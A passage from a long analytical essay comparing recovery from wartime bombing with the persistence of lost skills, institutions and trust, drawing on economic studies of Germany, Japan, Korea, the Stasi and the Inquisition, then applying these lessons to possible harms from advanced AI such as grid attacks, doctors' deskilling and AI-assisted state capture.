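The first row's regression also implies that an occupied city with no Jewish residents would have ended up about 16 percent larger than a similar unoccupied one. It is hard to see why occupation would help a city grow. This figure could easily be due to chance, but if it were real, it would cancel the whole 13 percent loss in the average occupied city. The regression is therefore better evidence about differences between occupied cities than about how much the occupation reduced their size.

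The figures on social class raise another doubt. In the six occupied regions with relatively large Jewish populations, the share of people in white-collar work rose from 16 percent in 1939 to 18 percent in 1959 and 29 percent in 1989. The share had passed its prewar level within twenty years, so the argument has to be that it would otherwise have been higher still. These regions' lead over occupied regions as a whole fell from 0.7 percentage points in 1939 to 0.3 points in 1989. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain a large gap in city size, though broad regional averages could hide bigger changes in particular cities and professions.

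Even so, Acemoglu and colleagues offer a useful explanation for why their results differ from those for Japan and Vietnam. A disaster that kills people from every part of society leaves survivors with roughly the old mix of skills, while targeting the educated changes that mix. (The Khmer Rouge also did this in Cambodia.) We can learn little about the second kind of loss from studies of bombed cities.

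The loss of skilled people may also be harder to recover from under central planning. In a market economy, a shortage of doctors raises their pay, which draws more people into medicine. Soviet workers could change jobs, but the state set their pay and decided where to open hospitals. After the war, the state also discriminated against Jews in government work and university admissions, which would have made it harder for survivors to return to their old professions.

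### Children who did not recover with their cities

Waldinger measured departments, and Acemoglu's team measured cities. Other economists have followed people who were children during the bombing and found lasting harm even where the buildings were rebuilt.

In *Children of War* (2014), Mevlude Akbulut-Yuksel compared Germans who were of school age during the war with people born later in the same areas, then checked whether the gap was larger where bombs had destroyed more homes. Suppose wartime pupils in a badly damaged city averaged 9.0 years of schooling and those born later averaged 10.0, while the figures in a lightly damaged city were 9.6 and 10.2. The gaps are 1.0 and 0.6 years, so the estimated loss from the heavier destruction would be 0.4 years of schooling.

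That is the average loss she found. In the hardest-hit cities it was 1.2 years. As adults, the exposed children were also about a centimetre shorter, were less satisfied with their health, and earned about 6 percent less. Destroyed schools and missing teachers probably explain much of the lost schooling.

Citywide figures would barely show this loss of schooling. If children born over a ten-year period each lose 0.4 years of schooling, and the workforce contains people born over 45 years, average schooling in the workforce falls by only about 0.09 years. Those people live with the loss all their lives, though it disappears from the city's statistics when they retire.

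### Lower wealth two generations later

The harm may have reached their children too. Halbmeier and Schröder (2025), in *The Long-Term Implications of Destruction During the Second World War*, matched records of destroyed housing in 1,739 West German towns and cities to a modern survey of people's wealth and birthplaces. Because the match is by birthplace, the results include people who moved away, whom studies of recovering cities leave out.

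Their main sample contains 1,816 people born between 1931 and 1945, whose wealth the survey recorded at around the age of 60. On average the war had destroyed 19 percent of the housing in their birthplace. Their average wealth was about €185,000, and Halbmeier and Schröder estimate that without the destruction it would have been about €24,000, or 13 percent, higher. For people born after the war, wealth would have been 17 percent higher without the damage to their father's birthplace, or 13 percent higher without the damage to their mother's. (These two figures come from overlapping families and should not be added together.)

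These estimates adjust for pre-war incomes, wealth and population density. When the researchers instead used distance from London as an instrument, because most of the bombers flew from England, the figure for the older generation rose from 13 to 74 percent. The lower estimates are more plausible. A figure of 74 percent is hard to believe when the war had reduced the value of German real estate by about 22 percent and compensation then made up part of the loss. Distance from London probably captures other differences between regions, such as Bavaria's post-war success, although leaving out one state at a time did not change the results much.

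It is less clear how much of this is a loss of human capital. Le Thy Ha objects that the wealth gap may simply reflect the houses and land that the parents lost. Halbmeier and Schröder found that people from heavily bombed places were no less likely to have received an inheritance. But their measure records only whether someone inherited, not how much, so a family that passed on a small savings account would count the same as one that passed on a house.

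Lower education explains about a fifth of the gap in both generations. In the younger generation, lower earnings also explain about a fifth of the gap linked to the father's birthplace. Most of the gap has no known explanation. Some of it may not be harm, since other research suggests that Germans who experienced the destruction came to care less about owning a home and more about things like travel.

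### How lost skills can be replaced

Even in peacetime, each generation of skilled workers retires or dies, and schools and workplaces pass most of their skills on to younger people. If schools and workplaces keep running after a disaster kills or scatters skilled adults, the next generation can fill the gap. In the bombed Vietnamese villages, for example, people born after the war showed no clear sign of having less schooling, although their jobs and incomes still seemed worse.

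Some families respond to disaster by investing more in education. After 1945 the Soviet Union took over eastern Poland, and many Poles there had to leave their homes. *Forced Migration and Human Capital* (Becker, Grosfeld and colleagues, 2020) found that the descendants of these migrants have about one more year of schooling than other Poles. The researchers think that losing their property taught these families to value education because nobody could confiscate it. This is evidence against the view that war inevitably lowers education, though these families had lost their land rather than their schools.

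Immigrants can replace lost skilled workers faster, because they arrive already trained. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, thousands of Huguenots (French Protestants) settled in Prussia, often in towns that had lost many people to war and plague. Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, found that more than a century later, textile workshops were more productive in the towns where more Huguenots had settled. Besides replacing lost people, the Huguenots brought techniques that the locals had not known.

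Immigration helps only if people elsewhere still have the skills and want to come. Göttingen could not have replaced its mathematicians this way in 1934, when the people most able to fill the posts were leaving Germany.

### What documents can and cannot restore

Books can preserve a great deal of knowledge. A trained reader can use a mathematical proof, a table of material strengths or the formula of a drug even if everyone who worked on it is dead, and the knowledge survives a fire if there is a copy in another city. It still depends on people, because a chemistry journal is of little use where nobody has studied chemistry.

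Other skills are difficult to write down because the people who have them aren't aware of everything they do. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this in the early 1970s, when several British laboratories were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that no laboratory succeeded using published descriptions alone. Everyone who built a working laser had been in contact with someone who already had one. The articles were accurate, but they left out details their authors took for granted or had never noticed.

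The United States lost a technique of this kind without any war. In the 1980s it manufactured a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for nuclear warheads. When the government wanted more in the 2000s, it no longer knew how to make the material. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency responsible had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. The problem cost about $69 million and delayed refurbishing the warheads by at least a year.

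Better records might not have been enough. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, engineers eventually rebuilt the process but found that the new material was faulty. The material needed an impurity that had been present in the original ingredients, but modern cleaning methods removed it. The original workers had made good Fogbank only by repeating what had worked before. They did not know that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded its importance.

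The engineers recovered the technique because they had money, modern laboratories and samples of the old material to study. The knowledge had disappeared because people stopped using it, not because a bomb destroyed it. People could lose skills they hand over to AI in the same way.

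## Do damaged institutions and trust recover?

Some institutions recover quickly. West Germany and Japan had new constitutions and elected parliaments within about four years of surrender. But economists have found lower trust in parts of East Germany long after its secret police disappeared, and lower incomes in Spanish towns two centuries after the Inquisition.

Institutional and epistemic damage may last longer than physical damage because it harms the means of repair. To replace a bombed house, the owner needs a title that a court will uphold, a lender who trusts her and an honest survey of which walls are safe. A city that repairs 10 percent of its remaining damage each year will have repaired half of it after 6.6 years. If distrust halves that rate to 5 percent, the same repairs take 13.5 years, and if nobody can establish who owns the land, the city may not rebuild at all.

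To test whether damaged institutions and trust recover, we need to know whether the cause of the damage was still operating. A trade ban does harm every year it is in force, but that doesn't show the harm is hard to undo. Harm that lasted after its cause ended is better evidence of that.

### A border that lasted forty years

In 1949 Germany's occupation zones became two states, and local trade across their border stopped. Redding and Sturm (2008) followed 119 West German cities from 1919 to 2002. Twenty of them, including Hamburg, Kassel and Göttingen, were within 75 kilometres of the border.

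Before the war these 20 cities had grown about as fast as the rest. Between 1950 and 1988 they grew 0.75 percentage points a year more slowly (standard error 0.18), which left them about 25 percent smaller than they would otherwise have been. (The paper puts the decline at around a third, but that is how much the other cities gained relative to them.) Small cities, which depend more on customers elsewhere, fell behind by 1.1 points a year. For large ones the gap was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

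Other explanations fit less well. Industry mix doesn't seem to explain the gap, which was slightly larger when each border city was paired with a more distant one that had similar industries. Fear of invasion doesn't seem to have driven people away either, since only 3 percent of West Germans in a 1954 poll named a future war among their most serious worries.

In the same data, a city that had lost 40 percent of its homes to bombing grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster in the 1950s than an undamaged one, but no faster after 1960. The border was still slowing growth in the 1980s. The bombed cities may have stopped catching up before they had fully recovered, since Brakman and colleagues found only a partial recovery.

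Institutions were the same in all 119 cities, so the study measures the effect of losing markets, not of losing courts or trust. It shows that a political barrier can hold a city back for longer than the loss of many of its houses, because residents can rebuild houses but cannot open the border. Subsidies did not make up for the lost markets, although the border region received roughly half of West Germany's spending on regional policy in the 1970s and 1980s.

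After Germany's reunification removed the barrier in 1990, the average border city still grew 0.14 percentage points a year more slowly than other cities from 1992 to 2002. The gap had been 0.27 points in the 1980s, but the improvement is within the margin of error. Redding and Sturm expected a larger recovery later. They note that East Germans had much less to spend at first, with income per person of $8,679 in 1990 against $23,915 in the West, and that the border subsidies ended by 1994. But the slow start also fits what happened in south-western Germany, where people who had settled on one side of a border had little reason to move after it disappeared.

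### One country, two governments

The division of Korea shows how much a change of regime can do. Koreans had lived under one government for centuries when the United States and the Soviet Union split the peninsula in 1945. The North had most of the heavy industry and electricity. By American estimates, bombing during the war of 1950–53 left 18 of the North's 22 largest cities at least half destroyed.

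North Korea rebuilt with Soviet and Chinese help, and by many estimates its income per person kept up with the South's until around 1970. South Korea's central bank estimates that by 2023 income per person in the South was about thirty times the North's. For a gap that size to open over seventy years, the South had to grow almost 5 percentage points a year faster on average.

The loss of buildings can't explain this gap, which opened after people had replaced them. In the growth model used earlier, the North's productivity (A) would have to be about a tenth of the South's to produce a thirtyfold gap. The two countries' institutions are the most obvious possible explanation, but not the only one. The North spent heavily on its army, lost Soviet support in 1991 and has faced sanctions, while the South had American aid and access to rich export markets. Democracy alone doesn't explain the gap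 either, because the South was a dictatorship for most of the years in which it pulled ahead.

However, we can learn little about repair from Korea, because the North's government is still in place and nobody has yet seen how fast the country would recover without it.

### After the informers had gone

East Germany is more useful here because its secret police, the Stasi, ceased to exist in 1990. In the 1980s about 1 percent of the population worked as unofficial informers. They kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

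Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, asked whether places that had more Stasi informers were still different after reunification. A simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people already distrusted the state. The researchers therefore used the boundaries between Stasi districts. The number of informers could change sharply there because each district office decided how to watch its own territory, while almost everything else in East Germany followed orders from Berlin.

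Suppose two neighbouring counties have the same schools, factories and laws, but one is in a district whose office recruited 12 informers per thousand people and the other is in a district whose office recruited 8. If trust is lower in the first county after 1990, the extra informers are a likely cause. For each county, the researchers used the recruitment rate in the rest of its district, so that local unrest could not explain the result.

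An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, which is a little over a third of the average, had these effects:

| Outcome after reunification | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Willingness to pay back unkindness | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
| Income | €84 a month lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |

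People in heavily watched counties were also less interested in politics and less likely to be self-employed. The effect on any one person's trust is small. It would move someone at the median to about the 46th percentile. If the effect on income grew in proportion to the number of informers, the whole network would have cost the average East German almost €250 a month. This figure is a guess, because no county was free of informers. Comparing counties also leaves out any distrust that spread across the whole country.

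The study provides decent evidence that the harm outlived the Stasi, but less evidence that lost trust caused the loss of income. Trust fell before incomes did, which is consistent with that explanation. But Lichter and colleagues also found that lower education explains much of the economic effect, and they think distrust discouraged people from investing in schooling. The East German state also kept people it considered unreliable out of universities, so some of the education may have been lost directly, without any change in how much people trusted each other. There were also only 15 districts, which limits the number of independent comparisons.

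Other research suggests that East Germans' attitudes changed slowly. *Does Democracy Foster Trust?* (Rainer and Siedler, 2009) found that East Germans trusted other people less than West Germans did just after reunification, and that their trust had not risen after a decade of democracy. The distrust persisted largely among people who had done badly in the new economy, so unemployment may have sustained it after the Stasi was gone. *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) estimated that eastern and western views on government redistribution would take one to two generations to converge.

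### Three and a half centuries of the Inquisition

Spain is the closest case of long repression of inquiry. From about 1480 to 1834, the Inquisition tried people for heresy, usually after secret denunciations, and controlled which books they could print or own. People could lose their property or their lives for an unusual opinion, so it was safer not to read widely or discuss ideas with strangers.

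In *The long-run effects of religious persecution*, Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021) used records of more than 67,000 trials to compare Spanish municipalities where the Inquisition had been more and less active. Those with more persecution now have lower incomes (inferred from light at night), less education and less trust. They estimate that Spain's output would be about 4 percent higher today if there had been no Inquisition.

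Drelichman and colleagues found that the differences remain after adjusting for historical signs of wealth and religiosity, which makes it less likely that they arose only because the inquisitors chose places that were already poor or unusually devout. The Inquisition also had a reason to prefer rich places, because it funded itself partly from fines and confiscations. An earlier paper, Vidal-Robert's *Long-run effects of the Spanish Inquisition* (2014), suggests that the harm began while the tribunals were still operating. It found that a thousand more trials in a region or province were associated with urbanisation rates 3 to 5 percent lower.

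It is harder to explain how an effect could survive for two centuries after Spain abolished the institution. Parents with little schooling tend to have children with little schooling, and wary parents may teach their children to be wary. But Spain has since had civil wars, a dictatorship, mass migration to the cities and universal education, and any of these could have widened or erased the original differences.

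The whole estimated loss is also equal to only about one year of Spain's growth between 1960 and 2000, when income per person rose roughly fivefold, or about 4 percent a year. The Inquisition could still have done much more damage than this estimate shows, because censorship applied everywhere, and comparing Spanish towns can't measure the harm that banning a book did to all of them.

### When bombs weakened local government

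The distinction between physical and institutional damage does not always hold during a war. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2018) used the rounding of hamlet security grades to study the wartime effects of American air strikes on South Vietnamese communities.

Compared with no bombing, an average level of bombing made it about 21 percentage points less likely that a village had filled the posts on its governing committee, and about 25 points less likely that the local government collected taxes. Access to primary school fell by about 16 points, and participation in non-communist civic organisations by about 13. The bombing was supposed to strengthen the South Vietnamese state, but it weakened the state and made the communist insurgents more active.

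Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two American commands. The army relied on overwhelming firepower, while the marines put more effort into protecting villages and providing services. Hamlets on the marines' side had fewer insurgent attacks, and people there had a better opinion of the United States and of their own government. The two commands may have differed in other ways, but this result agrees with the finding on air strikes.

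So a count of destroyed buildings understates the harm the bombing did. But the study measured these effects over months and years of war, and the government whose village committees and taxes it tracked fell in 1975, so we can't tell whether the committees would have recovered in peacetime. The school closures could have had a longer effect, and may explain some of the income gap that Le Thy Ha found in 2018.

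### New constitutions in ruined countries

West Germany and Japan are the best evidence that institutions can recover fast. Japan held a general election eight months after its defeat, and women could vote in it. American officials drafted a new constitution for Japan in about a week in February 1946. The Japanese parliament revised and passed it, and it came into force in May 1947. In West Germany, towns in the American zone began electing councils in January 1946, and the new state had a constitution and a national parliament by September 1949.

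At that point West German cities were still short of several million homes. West German institutions recovered before the buildings did, the opposite of what the argument about repair predicts.

The occupiers made this possible partly by force. When Hatoyama Ichiro's party won the most seats in Japan's 1946 election, the occupation authorities barred him from office because they thought he had supported conquest. He became prime minister in 1954, two years after the occupation ended, and tried to revise the constitution so that Japan could rearm. He failed, and nobody has amended it since, even though the occupiers are no longer there to enforce it.

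Both countries also had earlier institutions to build on. They had held contested elections in the 1920s, and they kept most of their civil servants, including many in West Germany who had served the Nazis. Trained judges and tax collectors were available, just as skilled workers were available to rebuild the cities.

Foreign occupation does not guarantee good institutions. The United States and its allies spent twenty years building a new state in Afghanistan, and it collapsed in 2021 as they withdrew. In East Germany, the Soviet occupiers built a dictatorship modeled on their own.

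Trust recovered in West Germany, but much more slowly than parliaments did. In surveys for Almond and Verba's *The Civic Culture* (1963), only 7 percent of West Germans named their political institutions as something they were proud of, compared with 85 percent of Americans. Only 19 percent of West Germans agreed that most people can be trusted. By the mid-1970s, after about thirty years of peace and rising incomes, nearly 40 percent agreed.

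Beliefs that people absorb when young may last for life. *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) reports that in surveys from 1996 and 2006, Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still much more likely to hold extreme anti-Semitic views than those born earlier or later. Defeat, occupation and half a century of democracy had not fully changed their minds. But their children were much less likely to share these views, so the damage was already fading from the population as a whole.

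### Could defeat help?

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that losing a war can improve a country's institutions. His argument starts from the incentive small groups have to seek rules that benefit them at the country's expense. Suppose an industry with 1 percent of a country's income lobbies for a rule that earns it $1 million and costs the whole country $50 million. The industry bears only about 1 percent of that cost, or $500,000, so it still gains. Such groups are slow to organise but rarely disband. A country that stays stable for a long time therefore accumulates them, and they slow its growth.

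Dictatorship, defeat and occupation had eliminated many of these groups in Germany and Japan, while Britain's had survived. Olson thought this helped explain why Germany and Japan grew so much faster than Britain after the war.

The theory is partly right about who defends bad rules, but the post-war growth rates are weak evidence for it. The standard growth model predicts that countries that have lost much of their capital will grow fast for a while anyway. Some of the old groups also came back. The American occupation broke up Japan's big family-owned business groups, but many of their companies soon formed new alliances with each other. Defeat doesn't seem to help in general, either, since Chupilkin and Kóczán found that losers suffered lasting income losses more often than winners did.

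### How the war changed Japanese voters

Even if cities regain their population within twenty years, the war may not disappear from their politics. Inoue, Weinstein and Yamagishi (2025) found that it persisted in Japanese cities, in *Martyrs, Morale, and Militarism*, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. They studied voting in 300 cities for the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which Hatoyama helped to found in 1955 and which has wanted to revise the constitution ever since.

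Bombing damage and military deaths had opposite effects on support for Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Between 1958 and 1993, the LDP's share of the vote was 3.4 percentage points lower in heavily bombed cities (those at the 90th percentile of destruction) than in undamaged cities. It was 10.1 points higher in cities that had lost many soldiers than in those that had lost few. Both differences were still detectable in 2021, when few people who remembered the war were alive.

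Soldiers from the same town usually served together, so a town's losses depended on where the army sent its regiment. Only 162 of the 2,727 men in a regiment from Kagoshima survived, because it went to Iwo Jima. A regiment from Fukuoka spent the war in Taiwan and saw no combat. There are no counts of dead soldiers by city, so Inoue and colleagues estimated losses from the ratio of women to men among people aged 20 to 44 in 1950. A city could also have a high ratio because its mills attracted young women, but adjusting for the ratio in 1930 made little difference.

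They also estimate that without the bombing, the LDP would have won 313 of the 467 seats in the lower house in 1960 instead of 296. That would have been just enough for the two-thirds majority needed for a constitutional amendment, though the party would also have needed two-thirds of the upper house. The estimate is uncertain, since the party still falls short in a fifth of their simulations.

This is a lasting effect of destruction, but it is not obviously damage. If the estimate is right, the bombing helped protect a constitution that the occupiers had imposed. The effect also depended on what politicians did. From 1996 the LDP governed in coalition with pacifist parties and had less chance of changing the constitution. By the paper's estimates, the gap linked to soldiers' deaths then fell from 10 points to about 3, and the gap linked to bombing fell from 3.4 to about 1.4. Both gaps had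 been steady for decades before they dropped, whereas fading memories of the war alone should have shrunk them gradually.

### History or geography?

Many studies find that events centuries ago still affect the same places today. The economist Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many of these results may be coincidences that arise because nearby places tend to be alike.

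Neighbouring towns tend to be alike. Suppose a researcher has data on 900 towns in nine regions, and all the towns within a region have the same history and income. The researcher effectively has only nine independent observations. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, the reported standard error is √(900/9) = 10 times too small. A result that appears to be five times its standard error is really only half its standard error, which could easily be due to chance.

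Real data are less extreme than this, so Kelly tested how much the problem matters in practice. In 27 studies from leading journals, he replaced the historical variable with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the noise often predicted modern outcomes better than the historical variable did. The historical variables could also predict made-up modern outcomes.

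Defenders of this research can reply that good studies compare neighbours on either side of a boundary, or the same places before and after an event, rather than distant regions. Adjusting for every regional pattern can also remove a real effect if the persecution or the war varied by region. So Kelly's criticism means that a strong correlation on a map is much weaker evidence than it appears, but it doesn't show that any particular finding is false.

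The studies in this section differ in how easily other differences between places could explain their results. The inner-German border study is the least vulnerable, because the two groups of cities grew at similar rates until 1939 and diverged after 1949, and fixed geographic differences can't explain that timing. The Stasi study compares neighbouring counties and finds larger effects where both sides of a boundary had belonged to the same province before the Nazi period. Inoue and colleagues compare cities within the same prefecture and adjust for latitude and longitude. The Inquisition study is more vulnerable because persecution varied across broad areas of Spain, as do soil, climate and distance to markets.

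### The recoveries nobody studies

Another reason to expect studies to overrepresent lasting damage is that institutions that recovered leave no trace in today's data, so economists have nothing to explain.

Suppose there have been 100 episodes of severe repression, and the effects of 80 of them faded within a generation. Economists study all 100 and detect the 20 lasting effects, plus about four false positives at the usual 5% significance level. If only positive results seem worth publishing, readers will find about 24 studies reporting lasting damage and none reporting recovery, even though the effects faded in 80 of the 100 cases.

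The research on bombing has less of this problem. Davis and Weinstein followed every large Japanese city, whatever had happened to it. Their finding attracted attention because recovery was surprising, whereas in research on repression the surprising result is that the damage persists. Comparing the two sets of studies will therefore make physical damage look more temporary, relative to institutional damage, than it is. The size of this bias is hard to estimate because nobody has compiled a list of damaged institutions chosen without regard to what became of them.

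### What lasted and what people repaired

How long the cause of the damage lasted seems to matter a good deal. The Nazis ruled for 12 years, so Germans aged 33 or over in 1945 had been old enough to vote in the last free national election before the dictatorship. When East Germany held a free election in 1990, only people aged about 78 or over had voted in one before. Some fifteen generations grew up under the Inquisition without knowing anything else. After a short interruption, people who remember how the old institutions worked can teach others, just as surviving electricians can train apprentices.

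Recovery also depends on whether somebody gains from the damage. North Korea's rulers would lose everything if its institutions changed, and the Inquisition's officials lived partly off the people they convicted. Nobody benefits in this way from bomb damage, and people living nearby usually want it repaired. In Germany and Japan, defeat removed many of those who had gained from the old order, though in Japan a party with a reason to keep the constitutional question open kept the war in the country's politics for decades. This is a better explanation of why bad institutions survive than of why distrust does. By 1991 hardly anyone in Germany could gain from the distrust the Stasi had left behind, but it still lasted.

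Formal institutions can recover much faster when outsiders provide a model and enforce it. East Germany adopted West Germany's currency, courts and laws within a year. But East Germans did not grow more trusting of each other over the following decade, because trust depends on people's experiences, which outsiders cannot supply. Trust grew in West Germany after the war, when most people's lives were improving, but not among East Germans who lost their jobs.

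West Germany and Japan both had a fairly short dictatorship, defeated elites, and an occupier with a model and the means to enforce it. Because they had all these advantages together, we can't tell which mattered most or whether two would have been enough. But the cases do show that a single prediction can't cover all "institutional damage". Laws and parliaments have sometimes recovered faster than housing, while trust and deeply held beliefs have taken decades even in favourable conditions.

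## Which losses from advanced AI would resemble destroyed buildings?

A loss caused by advanced AI would resemble bomb damage if the cause stopped and the people able to repair the damage were still there. A cyberattack that destroyed part of a power grid would usually meet both conditions. The loss of a professional skill, the capture of a government and the collapse of trust in evidence are less like bomb damage, mainly because the AI that caused them might stay in use.

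Nobody seems to have applied the bombing studies to AI, so applying them here is an inference. People who write about recovering from AI-related harm mostly draw on other history, such as road safety and computer security.

### What the argument needs

If bombed places recovered because their people, knowledge and institutions mostly survived, damage to these should be harder to reverse than damage to buildings and machines. Some damage from AI would be physical and leave people, knowledge and institutions intact, while other damage would harm them directly.

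Japan's bombed cities kept most of their people, skills and laws. It is less certain that this is why they recovered, because no study compares them with similar cities that lost their institutions as well as their buildings. The nearest evidence comes from places that lacked something else. East German cities did not measurably recover under a government that spent its money elsewhere, and university departments that lost their best scientists stayed behind for decades after bombed departments had caught up.

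The two kinds of damage can also occur together, as they did in Vietnam's bombed villages. For example, a long blackout can kill hospital patients.

Even if institutions are essential for rebuilding houses, they may still be quick to replace. The argument needs separate evidence that institutions recover slowly, and that evidence is mixed. West Germany had a parliament before it had enough homes, but trust among West Germans took decades to grow.

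### The bombing stopped

The estimates of how fast Japan's cities recovered all measure growth after the air raids ended in August 1945. They may not apply to losses from an AI system that hospitals or governments keep using, because the system would continue to change conditions.

In Davis and Weinstein's equation for Japanese cities, a fraction ρ of any gap in a city's size carries over into the next period. If ρ is 0.25 and bombing leaves a city 0.40 log points too small, the gap shrinks to 0.10 in the next period and 0.025 in the one after. If an equally damaging raid hits the city every period, the gap just after each raid instead settles at 0.40/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.53. The city still recovers at the same rate between raids, but it never returns to its old size.

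In that example the gap would close once the raids ended. AI could also change the long-run position, as the end of demand for warships did in Kure. If AI does a job well and cheaply, few people will train for it, and the profession may not regain its old size. That isn't always a loss, since few accountants miss adding up columns by hand.

The table compares the four cases.

| Case | What people lose | What survives | Does the cause continue? | Closest historical evidence |
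|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack on a power grid | Equipment, and output during the blackout | Engineers, records, courts, other regions | Only if attacks recur | Bombed cities in Japan and West Germany |
| Professionals who rely on AI | Skill at working unaided | Textbooks, older colleagues, usually the AI itself | Yes, while they rely on it | Fogbank, and the universities that lost scientists |
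| A government captured with AI's help | Fair elections, independent courts, a way to remove rulers | Buildings, skills, memories of the old system | Yes, while the rulers hold power | North Korea, East Germany, the post-war occupations |
| A public that cannot judge evidence | The use of genuine evidence | Archives, laboratories, experts | Yes, while fabrication is cheap | The Inquisition and the Stasi, both only loosely similar |

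### A wrecked power grid

Hackers have caused blackouts without advanced AI. In December 2015 they cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. The utilities restored it within hours, partly by sending staff to close the switches by hand. A more skilled attacker could also destroy equipment. In a 2007 test, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only remote commands to its circuit breakers.

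AI could give more people that level of skill. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list power grids, schools and hospitals among the "under-defended" systems that will be at real risk.

Such an attack would destroy physical capital but leave the engineers and the courts in place, so the bombed cities are a good guide to whether the region would recover, though a poorer one to how long it would take. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a new one can take two years or more to arrive. Suppose the world's factories make 1,000 a year and one country loses 100. About five weeks' production could replace them if other buyers agreed to wait. If fifty countries each lost 100, replacing them would take five years' production, and some of the factories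 would have no power.

An attack normally ends when engineers shut the attackers out, though they may not be sure they have succeeded. But *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, suggests that damaging AI incidents may become "a persistent feature of the environment". It builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems with little slack will sometimes fail whatever safety devices people add.

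The plausible incidents that Jackson describes cost from millions to billions of dollars each, well below a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel much of the benefit of using AI. Even easily repaired damage becomes a lasting loss if it keeps happening. Suppose each year's incidents put 2 percent of a country's equipment out of action, and repairs fix half of whatever is broken within a year. The share out of action would eventually settle at 4 percent just after each year's incidents.

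### Doctors who rely on AI

The most direct evidence on AI and lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial of 685 patients in which this help raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

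A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after the doctors had begun using it regularly. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives a 95 percent range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that every doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

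But the study compares two periods and has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients in the later period could also have lowered the rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Sánchez likewise treats a single before-and-after study as a signal worth testing rather than proof of an effect.

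A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 millimetres across.

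| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change. For the experienced doctors, the low end of the range would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. That range overlaps with the Polish one, which runs from 0.53 to 0.89 around an odds ratio of 0.69. The trial is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a meaningful loss of skill.

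The studies also measured different things. AI helps doctors spot growths of 5 millimetres or less, but the outcome in the Norwegian study leaves out most of these, so a doctor who had become worse at finding them could look unchanged.

Whether the cause was temporary or continuing might explain the rest. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, and Budzyń and colleagues attribute the drop to "continuous exposure". In Norway, doctors no longer had the AI. Perhaps doctors pay less attention while they are used to having help, then readjust once they know it won't return. This is only a guess, because neither study tracked skill month by month after the AI was removed.

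Early training with AI might even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, though the study included only six doctors.

Some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable. If AI raises detection by 9 percentage points when it is running, and lost skill lowers it by 6 points when the AI is off, patients gain on average as long as the AI runs more than 40 percent of the time. The danger is an outage that hits every hospital at once, or an error that doctors no longer notice. Sánchez describes experiments in which people reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

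Skills would be much harder to recover if people stopped learning them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that people and firms may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over. Suppose doctors work for 40 years and medical schools stop teaching unaided diagnosis today. Half of working doctors would still have learned it after 20 years, but none would after 40. The profession would then have to work it out again from documents, as American engineers did with Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads.

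### A captured government

A small group could use AI to take control of a state, or to keep it permanently. The buildings, workforce and written laws might survive, but people would lose the power to remove their rulers, who would have a strong reason to stop them from regaining it.

Past governments have needed many people's help to stay in power. The Stasi relied on informers in almost every workplace. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed police waiting there did not fire. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers could use AI to watch everyone, predict protests and operate weapons, and so would depend less on people who might refuse an order.

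Rulers also depend on citizens for money. If people produce 90 percent of a country's output, a general strike cuts off most of the government's tax revenue. If AI systems produce 90 percent, the same strike costs the government about a tenth. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government in the second position to states that live off oil, which can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

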